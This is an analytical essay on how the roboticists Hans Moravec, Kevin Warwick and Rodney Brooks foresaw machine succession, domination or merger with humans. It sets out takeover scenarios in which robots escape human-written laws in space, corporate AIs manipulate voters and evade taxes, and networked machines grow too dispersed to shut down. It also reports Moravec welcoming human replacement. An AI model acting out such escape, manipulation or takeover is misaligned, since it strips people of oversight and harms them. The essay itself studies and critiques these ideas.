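# Roboticists who feared machine succession: Kevin Warwick, Rodney Brooks and Hans Moravec in the 1990s and early 2000s

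## Three robot builders and the question of what follows humanity

Machine succession is the idea that intelligent machines will replace human beings as the leading form of life on Earth. The theme is old in fiction. Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1921), which introduced the word "robot", ends with artificial workers destroying humanity. In the 1990s, roboticists began to debate the idea openly. Hans Moravec, Kevin Warwick and Rodney Brooks all held that a machine could in principle match a human mind, but they disagreed about what would come next. Moravec expected robots to displace humanity and was content with that outcome. Warwick warned that robots would rule over people. Brooks expected people to take so much machinery into their bodies that no separate humanity would remain for robots to displace.

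According to his online curriculum vitae, *Hans P. Moravec*, Moravec directed the Mobile Robot Laboratory at Carnegie Mellon University from 1980 to 2005 and became a research professor there in 1995. *Are Computers on a Pathway to Replace the Human Species*, a Los Angeles Times column of March 1999, reported that more than 300 people packed an auditorium at Indiana University for "The End of Humanity?", an event at which experts assessed his latest book and two others on the same theme.

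Warwick was professor of cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, at the University of Reading in England. Salon (1999) called him the futurist the British news was most likely to quote. The Royal Institution chose him to give its Christmas Lectures in 2000, a series for young people that Michael Faraday began in 1825. Times Higher Education reported that some scientists called him a "buffoon" when he was chosen. In *Cyborg off his Christmas tree*, Colton (2000) and the committee of Britain's largest society for artificial intelligence also complained that he distorted the image of the field.

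Brooks was the most eminent of the three by conventional standards. He directed the Artificial Intelligence Laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), which had a staff of 230 according to Salon (2002), and chaired iRobot, which he had co-founded. He had known Moravec since early in their careers. *Review of Flesh and Machines* (Kurzweil, 2002) mentions Brooks's story of first meeting Moravec, who was then living in his laboratory at Stanford.

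### The main texts

The dispute runs through a handful of books, a talk and a very short essay.

- October 1988: Moravec, *Mind Children* (Harvard University Press).
- September 1995: Warwick's talk to the British Association for the Advancement of Science, which Connor (1995) reported in *Machines 'could take over planet'* for the Independent.
- 6 March 1997: Warwick, *March of the Machines* (Century). A newspaper article of the following day, Warwick (1997), *Come in humans, your time is up*, gives the warning in a single page.
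- November 1998: Moravec, *Robot: Mere Machine to Transcendent Mind* (Oxford University Press).
- 2000: Brooks (2000), *People are Morphing into Machines*, a few paragraphs for Edge, a website that had asked its contributors to name the most important unreported story of the day.
- February 2002: Brooks, *Flesh and Machines* (Pantheon).

*Robot* has two dates in the literature. Moravec's list of publications gives November 1998, and his *Preview of a new book by Hans Moravec* links to reviews from that autumn. The library record for Moravec (1999), *Robot*, and Case (2000), *Progress in Robotics*, a review for applied mathematicians, both give 1999. Publishers often print the coming year in books they release in autumn, which would account for the difference.

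### What mobile robots could do in the 1990s

The forecasts in these texts went far beyond what robots could do at the time. In *The Universal Robot*, Moravec (1991) judged that the best robots cost as much as houses and had computers just powerful enough to simulate an insect's nervous system. They did a few jobs, such as welding and painting cars. As an example of the problem, he noted that Carnegie Mellon had produced two desk-sized computers that played chess at grandmaster level if somebody typed in the moves, but that robotics could offer only a complex and unreliable machine for finding and moving ordinary chess pieces.

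A mobile robot must also keep track of where it is. In *Rise of the Robots*, a December 1999 article for Scientific American, Moravec counted about 10,000 commercial mobile robots at work worldwide. The largest class carried materials around factories and warehouses, and most of these followed a wire under the floor that cost hundreds of thousands of dollars to install. More advanced models steered by bar codes, walls and doorways, but a specialist had to program each stretch of the route, and a blocked corridor could confuse them.

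Laboratory robots did better from the middle of the decade, when they began to draw their own maps from sonar or laser readings. The best could navigate office hallways for days before getting lost, but industrial customers wanted six months. They turned down machines that ran perfectly for a month and then wedged themselves into a corner, rolled over an employee's foot or fell down the stairs.

One success came in October 1995, when Navlab V, an experimental vehicle from Carnegie Mellon, crossed the United States from Washington to San Diego and drove itself more than 95 per cent of the way. A highway has much less clutter than a kitchen, though, and robots for offices, hospitals and homes hardly sold. According to Moravec's Encyclopædia Britannica article *robotics* (2003), the most successful was a mail cart that followed a track sprayed on the office floor. Its maker sold about 3,000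 in roughly a quarter of a century. Several small American firms tried to sell machines that navigated more freely, often for over $50,000 apiece, but none sold more than a few dozen in a decade. At the first RoboCup, a football tournament for robots held in Nagoya in 1997, finding the ball and pushing it was a major accomplishment.

Most of these figures come from Moravec, who was developing a navigation system for sale by 1999 and so had some interest in describing a market that lacked only better navigation. But Brooks, who had a different method and his own company, had no higher opinion of the state of the art. In *Flesh and Machines*, Brooks (2002) wrote that no computer vision system of the time could do much to separate an object from its background, understand a facial expression or tell the living from the nonliving.

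In the same Scientific American article, Moravec forecast that human-sized robots about as clever as lizards would be vacuuming and taking out the garbage by 2010, and that a freely moving machine with human intellectual capabilities would follow by 2040. He estimated that a typical personal computer of 1999 would need to become at least a million times more powerful to perform like a human brain.

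Warwick's dates are harder to establish. Connor reported that he allowed fifty years for a computer to match some human thinking abilities. Tech Monitor, citing the Daily Telegraph on what seems to be the same talk, reported him as saying that robots could be as intelligent as humans within fifteen years. Because these reports differ so much, no single year that the press attributed to him is very reliable. Brooks was the most cautious of the three, since he doubted that more computing power would be enough by itself.

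### Succession, domination and merger

The outcomes that the three men expected are easy to confuse, so this section uses fixed terms for them. Succession, as above, means that machines replace humans as the leading form of life on Earth, whatever then happens to humans. Domination means that humans survive under the control of machines more intelligent than they are. Merger means that human bodies take in so much technology that there is no longer a distinction between people and robots.

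If machines run the factories, laboratories and armies in 2100, the outcome for humans could be extinction, domination or merger. In extinction, no humans are left. In domination, humans survive on farms or as household pets, and the machines decide how they live. In merger, the population consists of beings made partly of flesh and partly of metal and silicon, with no clear line between people and robots. Machines still run everything after a merger, but they are also the people, so no one has been replaced.

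Moravec imagined that humans might live on for a time in comfort, on a kind of nature preserve, while machines expanded into space. This counts as succession because the machines lead. Whether it also counts as domination depends on who controls whom on the preserve, and Moravec hoped that people would have designed "tame" machines to look after them. Warwick's human pets have no such influence over the machines. Because domination is one form of succession, Moravec and Warwick were closer on who would end up in charge than their tones suggest. They differed over how humans would live afterwards and whether the change would be a loss.

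Readers at the time also confused these outcomes. Kirkus Reviews (1988) read *Mind Children* as a forecast of symbiosis in which "the robots won't take over", presumably because the book dwells on robotic proxies and copies of human minds. Ten years later, in the synopsis of *Robot*, Moravec wrote that robots could rather quickly "displace us from existence".

### Four questions

The three positions can be compared on four questions:

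- Will machines surpass humans?
- Would they treat humans well?
- Can altered humans keep up?
- Who counts as "us"?

The case for dreading intelligent machines is strongest under four assumptions: machines will surpass humans, they will treat humans badly, altering the human body cannot close the gap, and only human beings as they are now count as "us". Rejecting any of these weakens the case, and Warwick, Brooks and Moravec disagreed with different ones.

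The three came closest to agreeing on whether machines would surpass humans, but even there they differed in how confident they were. Moravec gave a date. Warwick told the British Association in 1995 that a more intelligent form of life was "possible", and eighteen months later he wrote as though human rule were certain to end. Brooks saw no reason in principle why a machine of silicon and steel could not be conscious, but he suspected that biology involved some mathematics nobody had yet recognised, and he allowed that people might not be clever enough to find it.

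Warwick reasoned from the way people treat animals that machines would not treat people kindly. Moravec thought that humans could probably arrange a comfortable retirement before they faded away, and that the future belonged to "wild" machines beyond human constraint. Brooks did not address the question separately in his 2000 essay, because he thought there would be no population of unaltered humans for the robots to treat well or badly.

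Warwick's position changed most on altering humans. In 1995 he raised the idea only in passing, when Connor quotes him as saying that people would fall behind unless they found ways of "clipping extra power on to our brains". By 2001 it had become his remedy. The British Computer Society's announcement of a talk he gave that February (BCS, 2001) describes a physical link between human and machine as the way for people to stay in control. Brooks was more confident and expected that "robot-people" would remain a step ahead of pure robots. Moravec described an operation in which a surgeon replaces a brain, layer by layer, with a computer simulation of it. This would let a person join the machines, but the patient in his story soon has little in common with the friends who stayed biological, so the operation hardly counts as a way for humans to keep up.

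Unlike the other questions, the question of who counts as "us" could not be settled by any robot, however capable. Two observers could agree on every physical fact about the world of 2100 and still disagree about whether humanity had survived. Moravec called the machines of the future "ourselves in more potent form", and someone who accepts that description will see a generation handing over to its children where Warwick saw the end of human dominance. In 1997 Warwick used "we" to mean the human race, a biological species with rivals. Brooks also included people with electronics wired to their nerves.

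The word "feared" fits Warwick but is a poor description of Moravec and Brooks. Moravec wrote that the thought of displacement alarmed him less than it did many others, which if anything understates his enthusiasm. Brooks neither feared nor welcomed a robot takeover because, he wrote, it "will never happen". He instead expected people to spend the first decades of the new millennium fighting over which alterations of the body to accept.

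## Moravec: robots as descendants rather than rivals

Moravec regarded intelligent robots as humanity's children. He called them "mind children" because he expected them to inherit what people know and value instead of their genes. He developed the idea over more than twenty years without setting it out as a formal argument, but it comes down to four premises and a conclusion:

1. Computers will become powerful enough to match the human brain, and by about 2040 robots will do every job better than people.
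2. Competition between companies and between countries makes this development impossible to stop.
3. The robots will inherit human knowledge and human values.
4. Descent by culture counts as descent, just as descent by genes does.
5. Therefore, if robots displace human beings, humanity has no more died out than it does when children take over from their parents.

Someone could accept all of Moravec's claims about computers and competition and still be as alarmed as Warwick, because only the claims about values and descent are reassuring.

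### The 2040 timetable

In *The Age of Robots*, Moravec (1993) estimated the computing power of the human brain by starting with the retina, the layer of nerve cells at the back of the eye. Scientists understood the retina better than any other large circuit in the human nervous system, and it detects edges and movement, as robot vision programs do. He estimated that a computer would need a billion calculations per second to do this as fast as the retina. Scaling up to the whole brain gave him ten trillion calculations per second, the power of ten thousand supercomputers of the day.

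In *Robots Inherit Human Minds*, Moravec (1994) wrote that the brain was a million times as powerful as a personal computer, a figure he still cited in 1999. Machine calculation had improved a thousandfold every twenty years for most of the century, and he expected this to continue for at least several more decades. At that rate, a personal computer would become a million times as powerful in forty years and match the brain around 2034.

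The date depends far more on whether computing power keeps growing and whether anybody can write the software than on getting the brain estimate right. In the 1993 essay, Moravec estimated that a robot of human ability would need three million MIPS (millions of instructions per second), and in the 1994 version he raised this to thirty million. At his rate of growth, the tenfold increase delays the date by less than seven years.

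Evolution made him optimistic about software. In *The Endless Frontier and The Thinking Machine*, Moravec (1978) pointed out that the ancestors of octopuses and humans diverged before either had a brain, yet both lines produced clever animals. He concluded that intelligence does not require improbable leaps, and he expected robot builders to follow the same path by adding abilities a few at a time. The example supports optimism about octopus-level intelligence more than about human intelligence, which evolution has produced only once.

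Moravec had also been wrong before. In *Superhumanism*, a 1995 interview for Wired, he told Platt that in the 1970s he had expected machines to reach human equivalence by the mid-1980s. Around 1978 he decided that it would take another twenty years and a supercomputer. He did a more rigorous calculation only later, using 100 data points he had collected on the progress of computers.

The table combines the dates he gave in the interview with the computing power he assigned to each generation of robots in 1994.

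| Date | What robots would do | Computing power | Comparable animal |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 2010 | Repair cars, clean bathrooms, assemble goods in factories | 1,000 MIPS | Reptile |
| 2020 | Learn from their own successes and failures | 30,000 MIPS | Mammal |
| 2030 | Plan a task by simulating it first | 1,000,000 MIPS | Primate |
| About 2040 | Do every job better than people | 30,000,000 MIPS | Human |

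The robots of 2010 would be "universal", meaning that one machine could do many jobs, as a games console plays many games. Those of 2020 would carry separate programs that issue reward and punishment signals. In *The Universal Robot*, Moravec imagined one that keeps banging its elbow while chopping beef in a cramped kitchen and gradually learns to use its other hand. The robots of 2030 would rehearse the recipe in simulation and get it right the first time. By 2040, robots would also have superhuman reasoning.

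Moravec told Platt that his projection was at least 50 per cent probable, though he sounded much more certain than that. His dates also soon changed. In an interview that Molloy (2001) reposted as *Robots Rising*, he expected the first universal robots by 2018.

### Why he thought nobody could stop it

In the 1978 essay Moravec asked why any sane person would not try to delay machines that were going to outclass people. He answered that societies compete much as organisms do, and those that expand fastest come to dominate. If the United States alone halted technological development, he argued, it would soon succumb to the Soviet military or to the economic success of its trading partners, and the ideals behind its decision would then matter as little as the opinions of a religious cult.

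This is a reasonable argument against one country stopping alone, but it does not rule out an agreement among all of them. Moravec called a worldwide halt an "evil and unlikely miracle" and predicted that it would end in extinction, because a virus, an asteroid or an exploding sun would sooner or later kill off a humanity that had stopped advancing. But he also noted that bigger disasters happen less often. If so, people could probably take an extra century to make the machines safe.

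By 1995 Moravec was discussing consumers as well as states. People would be free to choose whether to buy a housecleaning robot, then upgrade to one that learns, and later to one that claims to be conscious. He thought they would want each of these. He told Platt that people like himself had about as much influence as "mosquitoes pushing at a rolling boulder".

All this makes it likely that people will go on building better robots, but they could still restrict what the robots do. Moravec himself wanted heavy taxes on robot companies, compulsory laws inside their software and limits on the technology they could sell. These measures only make sense if people can influence how robots develop.

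### What makes a robot a descendant

Moravec held that humans have two forms of heredity, a biological one passed on through DNA and a cultural one passed from mind to mind through example, language, books and, more recently, machines. In *The Universal Robot* he argued that culture evolves much faster than biology, already contains far more information, and has been taking over functions from biology. With a fully intelligent robot, culture could exist without human bodies.

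Moravec wrote in *Mind Children* that human DNA would "find itself out of a job" (quoted in organism.earth's *All quotes from Hans Moravec's*). His book chapter *Human Culture* (1989) is subtitled "A Genetic Takeover Underway". In this takeover, culture takes over from genes, so anyone who identifies humanity with its culture can read it as good news.

The idea has some merit. Parents who adopt do not usually think that their family has ended, so shared genes cannot be essential to having a child. But the quantity of information robots carry is a poor reason for calling them our children. An encyclopaedia contains more of a culture than any ten-year-old does, yet nobody considers it a child. An adopted child, unlike an encyclopaedia, has skills, goals and values of its own, many of them learned from its parents. The claim that robots would be our descendants therefore depends heavily on the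 claim that they will have human values.

The comparison with a new generation has a further problem. Parents grow old and die whether or not they have children, and younger people live on after them. In Moravec's forecast, humans of all ages would be living on Earth when the machines took it over. If one branch of a family killed all the others, the family would survive, but it would be strange to call this the passing of a generation.

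### From paid retirement to takeover

Moravec expected succession to take a century or more. In the first stage, early in the twenty-first century, robots would put people out of work, which would create a problem for the robots' owners because robots do not buy goods. If wages disappeared, money would pile up in the automated industries, and in the extreme case warehouses would fill with goods that nobody could afford. Moravec proposed taxing the robot companies and paying out the proceeds as pensions, gradually lowering the retirement age until people received a pension from birth. He told Blair, in *Interview with robotics scientist Hans Moravec*, that this went against his "free-market reflexes" but that he saw no alternative.

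In the second stage of Moravec's forecast, all humans have retired by about 2050. His models were Kuwait and the United Arab Emirates, where oil money and foreign labour provide what robots would provide everywhere, and Switzerland, which he admired for its comfort and stability. Fully automated companies compete to invent things that jaded human customers will buy. Only humans can vote, so they set the taxes.

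Although Moravec regarded robots as humanity's children, he had few qualms about keeping very superior minds in "disenfranchised bondage", because he thought engineers could build robots to enjoy serving.

He also explained how people would keep control. A robot company would have an immensely powerful module for reasoning and planning, and a much simpler one that set its goals. People would write the law into the simpler module, including human rights and rules against monopoly, so the company would have no desire to cheat.

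The third stage begins when companies move their research into space, to escape high taxes on dangerous facilities and to use the room and energy there. A small "seed" colony could turn an asteroid into a factory of almost any size. If the parent company on Earth then goes bankrupt, its space division carries on with nobody in charge. Moravec told Platt that the result is "self-sustaining, superintelligent wildlife".

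He called these orphaned machines "Exes". The name also covered humans who had converted themselves into machines, whom he considered too dangerous to remain on Earth. In his scenario, the Exes redesign themselves, compete for matter and energy, and pack their thinking into ever smaller structures. Eventually a sphere of machine thought expands towards Earth, where regulation has slowed the local robots.

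### The dangers he conceded

Moravec acknowledged the risks in this plan. When Platt asked whether robot companies might steal from each other and evade their taxes, Moravec admitted that a malfunction could produce a "rogue corporation", which law-abiding companies would then have to suppress economically or by force. Platt objected that this was a second set of rules for robots that had broken the first, so the system still looked unstable. "It is unstable," Moravec agreed. He said everything would depend on how people designed the machines and the laws that controlled them, and he called this the most important thing humanity would ever do.

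His 1993 essay describes a danger that could arise without any malfunction. To win customers, companies would build increasingly accurate models of human psychology and use subtle cues to steer people, "like adults redirecting toddlers". He mentioned this almost in passing, but it weakens his safeguards, because he relied on human voters to keep the companies in check and the companies could manipulate those voters.

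Moravec also thought that people would lose in a completely free market. In *Why the future doesn't need us*, Joy (2000), who was chief scientist at Sun Microsystems, quoted a passage from *Robot* that compares humans to the marsupials of South America. Northern mammals wiped out those marsupials within a few thousand years of a land bridge joining the continents. Moravec argued that superior robots would do the same to humans by bidding up the price of matter, energy and space until people could not afford to live. Taxes would give humanity some "breathing room", perhaps for a long while. Joy called this a "textbook dystopia".

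Moravec did not expect Earth to hold out against the machines in space. "I don't think humanity will last long under these conditions," he told Platt.

### Replacing a brain one neuron at a time

Moravec's best-known thought experiment dates from his schooldays. According to Platt, another student insisted that no machine could ever be truly human. Moravec replied by imagining a person's neurons being replaced, one at a time, with artificial parts that do the same job. He asked at what point the humanness would disappear, and how anyone could prove that a wholly artificial being was not human if it still acted human in every way.

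In 1978 Moravec turned this idea into an early version of his brain-replacement operation, which a robot surgeon performs on a conscious patient:

- The surgeon examines a clump of about 100 neurons and writes a program that behaves exactly as the clump does.
- It wires the program to the edges of the clump, so that the program receives the same inputs as the neurons.
- The patient presses a button to switch between the neurons and the program, as often as they like.
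- If the patient notices no difference, the surgeon removes the neurons and moves on to the next clump.

By the end, a computer runs the patient's whole mind, and the patient has not lost consciousness or even their train of thought.

Concluding that the patient has survived requires assuming that a part which sends the same signals preserves everything that matters about the part it replaced, including whatever gives rise to conscious experience. Pressing the button cannot test this assumption, because if the program sends the same signals as the neurons did, the rest of the brain will react the same way and the patient will report no difference, whatever has happened to their experience.

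The argument also assumes that many harmless changes add up to a harmless change, which is not always true. Taking one grain from a heap of sand never seems to stop it from being a heap, but taking grains one after another eventually leaves no heap. Moravec could answer that his surgeon takes nothing away, since a working substitute replaces each part removed. That answer works only if the signals are all that matters.

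Even if Moravec was right about all this, it would show only that one person can continue in a machine, not that humanity continues in its robots. In his forecast, people and other robots build the robots that take over the solar system, and no human mind is moved into them, gradually or otherwise. A woman who has had the operation can expect to wake up in the machine, but her neighbour, who has not had it, cannot expect the same just because clever robots exist.

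The experiment does help Moravec in a more limited way. If it works, nobody can reject robots as heirs merely because engineers made them out of silicon. But his schoolboy test was whether an artificial being acts human in every way. A household robot designed to please its owner might pass that test, but the machines in space would fail it because they keep changing their form and may end up operating on a subatomic scale.

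Moravec himself separated the two claims. In the 1978 essay, he first described how "our intellectual, but not genetic, progeny" would inherit the universe, and asked whether people should not rejoice to see their culture made so robust. He then introduced the operation, under the heading "An Alternative", for people with "very egocentric world views" who did not want their creations to upstage them. But he did not promise that they would last forever as themselves. Once minds could copy themselves and trade memories, he wrote, the concept of "you" would become fuzzy.

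### Whom he counted as "us"

Moravec was calm even though he thought that the controls were unstable and that machines would eventually take the planet. When Platt called this "our demise", Moravec replied, "But I don't consider it a demise." He saw the robots as "a continuation of us".

In his 1978 essay, Moravec listed an invasion from the stars among the disasters that could destroy a humanity without advanced technology. He also forecast that superintelligent machines would arrive from space and take over the Earth. The two events might look exactly the same to the people living there, yet he considered the first a catastrophe and the second an inheritance. The main difference is that humans would have built the machines' ancestors, so the distinction depends heavily on what he meant by "us".

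Moravec also told Platt that the takeover would be "swift and painless", that the machines would take an interest in humans as their ancestors, and that Earth would not stay habitable forever anyway. He wondered who would want thousands more years of "the same old human soap opera". None of this would reassure someone who did not already see the robots as family, because people would still die.

Moravec's suggestion that the machines might bring people back is more substantial. He thought they could trace atomic events backwards in time and recreate human civilisation as a simulation, with very little effort. If they restored the same individuals, those people would have survived whether or not robots count as humanity's children. But he didn't tell Platt how they would do this, and it would depend on the machines wanting to.

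Many readers rejected his use of "us". Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, complained that *Mind Children* was as dangerous as *Mein Kampf*.

### Would human values survive in space?

The weakest part of Moravec's case is his repeated claim that robots will keep human values. In *Robot*, as quoted in The Futurist's *Robots* (1999), he wrote that intelligent machines will "share our goals and values". He explained that the robots of 2040 would do so because people would design them, teach them and decide what they found rewarding. But the robots that eventually take over in his scenario have escaped this supervision, and his description of their lives gives little reason to expect them to keep anything people taught them.

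In the 1993 essay, Moravec wrote that the laws built into the orphaned companies would "diminish in significance" as the machines altered themselves without direction from human voters. The Exes would plan their own development, but "Darwinian selection will remain the final arbiter". If an Ex fell behind its neighbours, one of them would probably eat it and reuse its matter, energy and useful thoughts. Humans who stayed too long on "slow Earth" before leaving might routinely meet the same fate. He compared those who got away to newly hatched turtles scrambling across a beach under greedy birds.

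Moravec saw the difficulty and had two replies. The first was that superintelligent beings could remember how billions of others had behaved, so one with a reputation for being trustworthy would find partners more easily than a cheat would. The second was that the Exes could not foresee the results of changing their basic principles, so they would rarely alter them. Each might constantly change its detailed design but almost never its "constitution". He expected Exes that had been companies to retain much of corporate law, and those that had been human to remain decent.

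Reputation gives powerful beings a reason to deal honestly with each other. It gives them much less reason to spare ordinary humans, who by this stage have nothing to trade and cannot hit back, because powerful beings can have a good reputation with each other without treating humans well.

The constitutions would slow the loss of human values but not prevent it. Moravec wrote that they too would evolve "by Darwinian processes", with the more effective versions becoming more common. Human values would then last only as long as they helped the companies that held them to compete. These values may not have been very human to begin with, since the companies were first instructed to obey the law, pay taxes and please customers, which leaves out most of what parents hope to pass on.

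Moravec could reply that children's values change too. A medieval peasant might find modern Europeans appalling but would still have to admit that they were his descendants. This reply preserves the claim that robots would be our descendants. But if robots count as our children whatever they value, then their being our children is no longer a reason to be pleased about them.

In 1978 Moravec had written that the machines would "certainly take along everything we consider important", including the information in people's minds. That may well be true, but machines could keep a record of our values without sharing them, just as a historian can know exactly why the Romans enjoyed gladiator fights without wanting to stage one.

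### The argument in 2026

*In Silicon Valley, the End of Humanity Has Always Been Part of the Plan*, by the journalist Webb Wright (2026), criticises the whole tradition of welcoming human replacement. Wright starts from a paper that Moravec wrote in 1987 and describes technology executives who believe that superintelligent machines are inevitable and that humans must step aside for them. The word "plan" in the title is important because it implies intent. Moravec could call himself a mosquito on a boulder, but people who run the companies that build the machines cannot so easily describe succession as something that merely happens to them.

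In Huxiu's *汉斯·莫拉维克：AI预言成真，但人类可能无法控制神经网络* (2026), a second-hand account of an interview with him at 77, Moravec still considers replacement by AI a natural change of generations, because no species lasts forever. He now accepts that it could end in an Oedipal conflict, with AI turning on the humans who made it. Infobae's *En 1988 anticipó inteligencia artificial de nivel humano en 2028* (2026) reports that he told New York magazine he was now a "spectator".

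According to Huxiu, Moravec also admits he was wrong about how engineers would build advanced AI. He had expected them to write it as a set of modules with functions they chose. Modern neural networks instead develop their abilities from data, and he doubts that people can constrain them with code. In his 1990s forecasts, the laws built into robots lost their force only once the robots reached the asteroid belt. If he is right about neural networks, people may be unable to build in such laws at all.

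## Warwick: why more intelligent machines would dominate people

Warwick agreed with Moravec that machines would outclass people, but he saw them as a rival species rather than as humanity's children. He looked at how people treat cattle and other less intelligent animals to work out how such a species would treat people.

His warning contains one argument about power and another about treatment. The argument about power is:

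1. Humans dominate other animals because humans are more intelligent.
2. Machines can become more intelligent than humans, whether or not they are ever conscious.
3. Therefore, machines will probably come to dominate humans.

The argument about treatment is:

1. Humans are more intelligent than other animals and treat them badly.
2. Therefore, greater intelligence does not guarantee kindness.
3. Therefore, people cannot rely on more intelligent machines to treat them well.

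In his 1995 talk to the British Association, Warwick relied mainly on the argument about treatment. Connor reported him saying that people could not count on robots being "nice and generous" when people were neither to less intelligent forms of life. In the Times Higher article of 7 March 1997, he relied on the argument about power. He asked what kept humans in the "number one position", ruled out strength and speed because many animals have more of both, and settled on intelligence. He then predicted, without arguing for it, that the machines' rule would bring human slavery, human farms and perhaps human pets.

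Warwick gave the shortest version of his argument in an interview with Christopher, in *Kevin Warwick*. He said humans are dominant because of "our intelligence, coupled with the power to do something about it", so anything with more of both would most likely be "in the driving seat".

The book combines the two arguments in a chapter set in 2050. Fehlinger (1999), in *Re: MEDIA: Professor cyborg*, a message to an online discussion list, copied out long passages from the 1998 edition, retitled *In the Mind of the Machine*. In these passages, machines keep humans as labourers for rough ground and awkward spaces. They castrate the labourers, trim their brains to remove anger, depression and abstract thought, and house them in dim, barely heated camps. A labourer starts at 12, works almost 16 hours a day, and is usually worn out and incinerated at 27 or 28. The few wild humans spend much of their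 time underground to escape gassing.

Most of this has a counterpart in farming, where people castrate bullocks and slaughter dairy cows when their milk declines. Andrew (1999) reviewed the same edition for the journal *Kybernetes*, under the title "In the Mind of the Machine", and called the chapter a "worst-case" scenario. Andrew added that Warwick later describes machines hunting humans for sport and perhaps staging gladiatorial combats.

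### How machines would pull ahead

Warwick told Salon in *Professor cyborg* (1999) that computers were already ahead of brains in speed, memory, mathematics and logic, and that they could sense ultrasound, infrared, X-rays and gamma rays, which people cannot. He also argued that a brain has little room to grow, but people can keep adding to a machine or a network of machines. In the 1995 talk he said that machines would be able to copy themselves, as living things do.

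He concluded from these advantages that machines would not stay level with people for long. A computer that could reason as well as a person would also have a computer's speed and memory, so it would be ahead almost from the start. This seems right, but it depends on machines reaching the human level at all. In 1995, Warwick argued that they could, mainly on the grounds that no scientific or mathematical theory ruled it out. Scientific American's *Will Artificial Intelligence Surpass Our Own?* makes the same point and adds that competition between governments and between companies will push engineers to build ever smarter systems. The lack of a known barrier is a good reason to take the possibility seriously, but it doesn't help predict when such machines might arrive.

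The best-known opponent on this point was Roger Penrose, an Oxford mathematician who argued that human consciousness depends on something no computer can calculate. Warwick told Christopher that a brain is an extremely complex network of cells with "nothing magic about it", and that he did not believe it had any uncomputable ingredients. Andrew had a more practical doubt, as he thought Warwick underestimated how much more flexible and powerful biological adaptation was than any adaptation yet seen in machines.

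Warwick's warning does not depend on machines being conscious, because a machine can outwit a person without feeling anything. Prospect's *Lock up your laptops*, an essay with a similar warning, points out that mammals replaced the dinosaurs without copying all their attributes. It adds that a machine without human consciousness might be more dangerous, since it could decide to eliminate people without a conscience to interfere.

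The advantage Warwick stressed most in 1997 was that machine intelligence can be spread over a network. He contrasted this with a human baby born with 1,000 times the normal brain power. People could probably give this superhuman "the concrete wellington treatment", he wrote, drop it into the Thames at night and sleep soundly. The superhuman has a single body, and other people control everything it needs while it grows up. Drowning would not work against an intelligence that runs on thousands of computers in different countries.

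This example creates a problem for Warwick, because if a few ordinary people can dispose of someone a thousand times as clever as they are, intelligence alone does not bring dominance. Dominance also requires allies, physical strength or at least a place to hide. Warwick partly recognised this when he wrote that a network with no physical means of affecting the world would be "limited to" taking over banking, running the Stock Exchange and arranging trade. Most people would consider that a lot of power, but people would have given it to the network themselves.

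### Dates and confidence in 1995 and 1997

In 1995, according to Connor, Warwick said that a machine takeover could begin by the end of the 21st century, roughly fifty years after computers matched some human thinking abilities. He described a takeover as the worst outcome rather than the one he expected. He also said that machines might never quite reach the human level, but that even then "we'll get bloody close".

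By March 1997 he had dropped most of these qualifications. He predicted that human rule would end "before long" and that machines would match people in the "not too distant future". The scenario in Warwick (1997), *March of the Machines*, has machines in full control by 2050, half a century earlier than the date in Connor's report. The publisher went further in its description of the book, claiming that robots could be as intelligent as humans in ten years. In 1999 Warwick told Salon that machines were 20 to 30 years from matching human intelligence, well after the publisher's date.

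Press reports of his forecasts conflict, so it is hard to know how far his own estimate moved. Tech Monitor, which gave the fifteen-year figure, also reported him as saying that soon afterwards the robots could decide to destroy the human race. The change in his confidence is clearer. In the 1997 article he used the word "certain" only for the claim that machines would become more and more intelligent, but he wrote almost as confidently about slavery and human farms. Swain (1998), in *The latest in silicon implants*, quotes the book's prediction that humans will be "as outmoded as the dinosaurs".

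The 1997 article contains no new evidence to support Warwick's greater confidence. The cautious version of his argument is much easier to defend, because even a small chance that machines will one day enslave people is enough reason to take precautions. But Warwick told readers to enjoy their time as top dog, and to justify that he needed to show that enslavement was likely.

Colton and the committee of the British AI society wrote in 2000 that most AI researchers did not share Warwick's predictions, and compared such forecasters to astrologers. They did not say which step of his argument was wrong, and they preferred to make no long-term predictions themselves. Their letter is therefore better evidence about his standing in the field than about the future of machines.

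### Intelligence and power

Andrew's most important criticism is that Warwick, in most of the book, equates intelligence with the power to dominate, which gives his reasoning "a flavour of tautology". If "more intelligent" just means "better able to dominate", then the claim that more intelligent machines would dominate people is true by definition.

Warwick pointed to chess and calculation as evidence that machines were catching up with people. These are good examples if intelligence means the ability to solve problems, but then he still has to show that the best problem-solvers end up in charge. If intelligence means the power to dominate, the conclusion follows from the definition, but winning at chess doesn't show that machines are gaining that power. Warwick's argument relies on both meanings, using the first to show that machines are becoming more intelligent and the second to show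 that they will rule.

Andrew noticed that Warwick meant more than one thing by intelligence. When Warwick wrote of "intelligent" interactions between people and machines, or was encouraged that visitors found his robots lifelike, he clearly had something other than domination in mind.

Warwick later defined intelligence differently. *Slaves of the machines* (2000), a Times Higher Education review of his book *QI*, quotes him calling it "a complex multi-dimensional facility" that no single number can measure. This avoids the tautology but makes it harder to say who is more intelligent. A machine might have a far better memory than a politician but be far worse at judging when a colleague is lying. Warwick would need to explain which of these abilities leads to control, yet in the same book he wrote that "the sword of life is intelligence", as though intelligence were a single ability.

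The best reply on his behalf is that the link between intelligence and power is a historical fact, not a definition. Bostrom (2009), in *Superintelligence*, argued that humans owe their position to their brains, not their muscles or teeth, because brains let them build complex societies and steadily accumulate technology and science. Here intelligence means the ability to invent and organise, and dominance means control over land, resources and other species. The claim that one led to the other is very plausible, and it is not a tautology because it could have turned out false.

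Bostrom's version also helps explain why the superhuman in the Thames loses. Humans gained control of the planet by working together and passing on what they learned over thousands of generations. A lone human without tools is in serious danger from a lion. Machines would need their own equivalent of tools and institutions, and at first they could get these only from people.

Thomas Donaldson, who reviewed the book for a magazine about cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them), objected that the cleverest people seldom run governments or businesses. According to Grigg's (1999) summary in *Re: MEDIA: Professor Cyborg*, a reply to Fehlinger on the same discussion list, Donaldson gave the example of brilliant, educated Greek slaves who served Roman masters and never rebelled, while lower-ranking slaves did.

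Warwick could answer that a Greek tutor was at most slightly more intelligent than his master, whereas humans are vastly more intelligent than cows. This is a fair reply about machines far more intelligent than people. But the first machines to overtake people would presumably do so by a small margin, which would put them in much the same position as the tutor. People would have some time to notice a problem while the machines were still weak enough to control.

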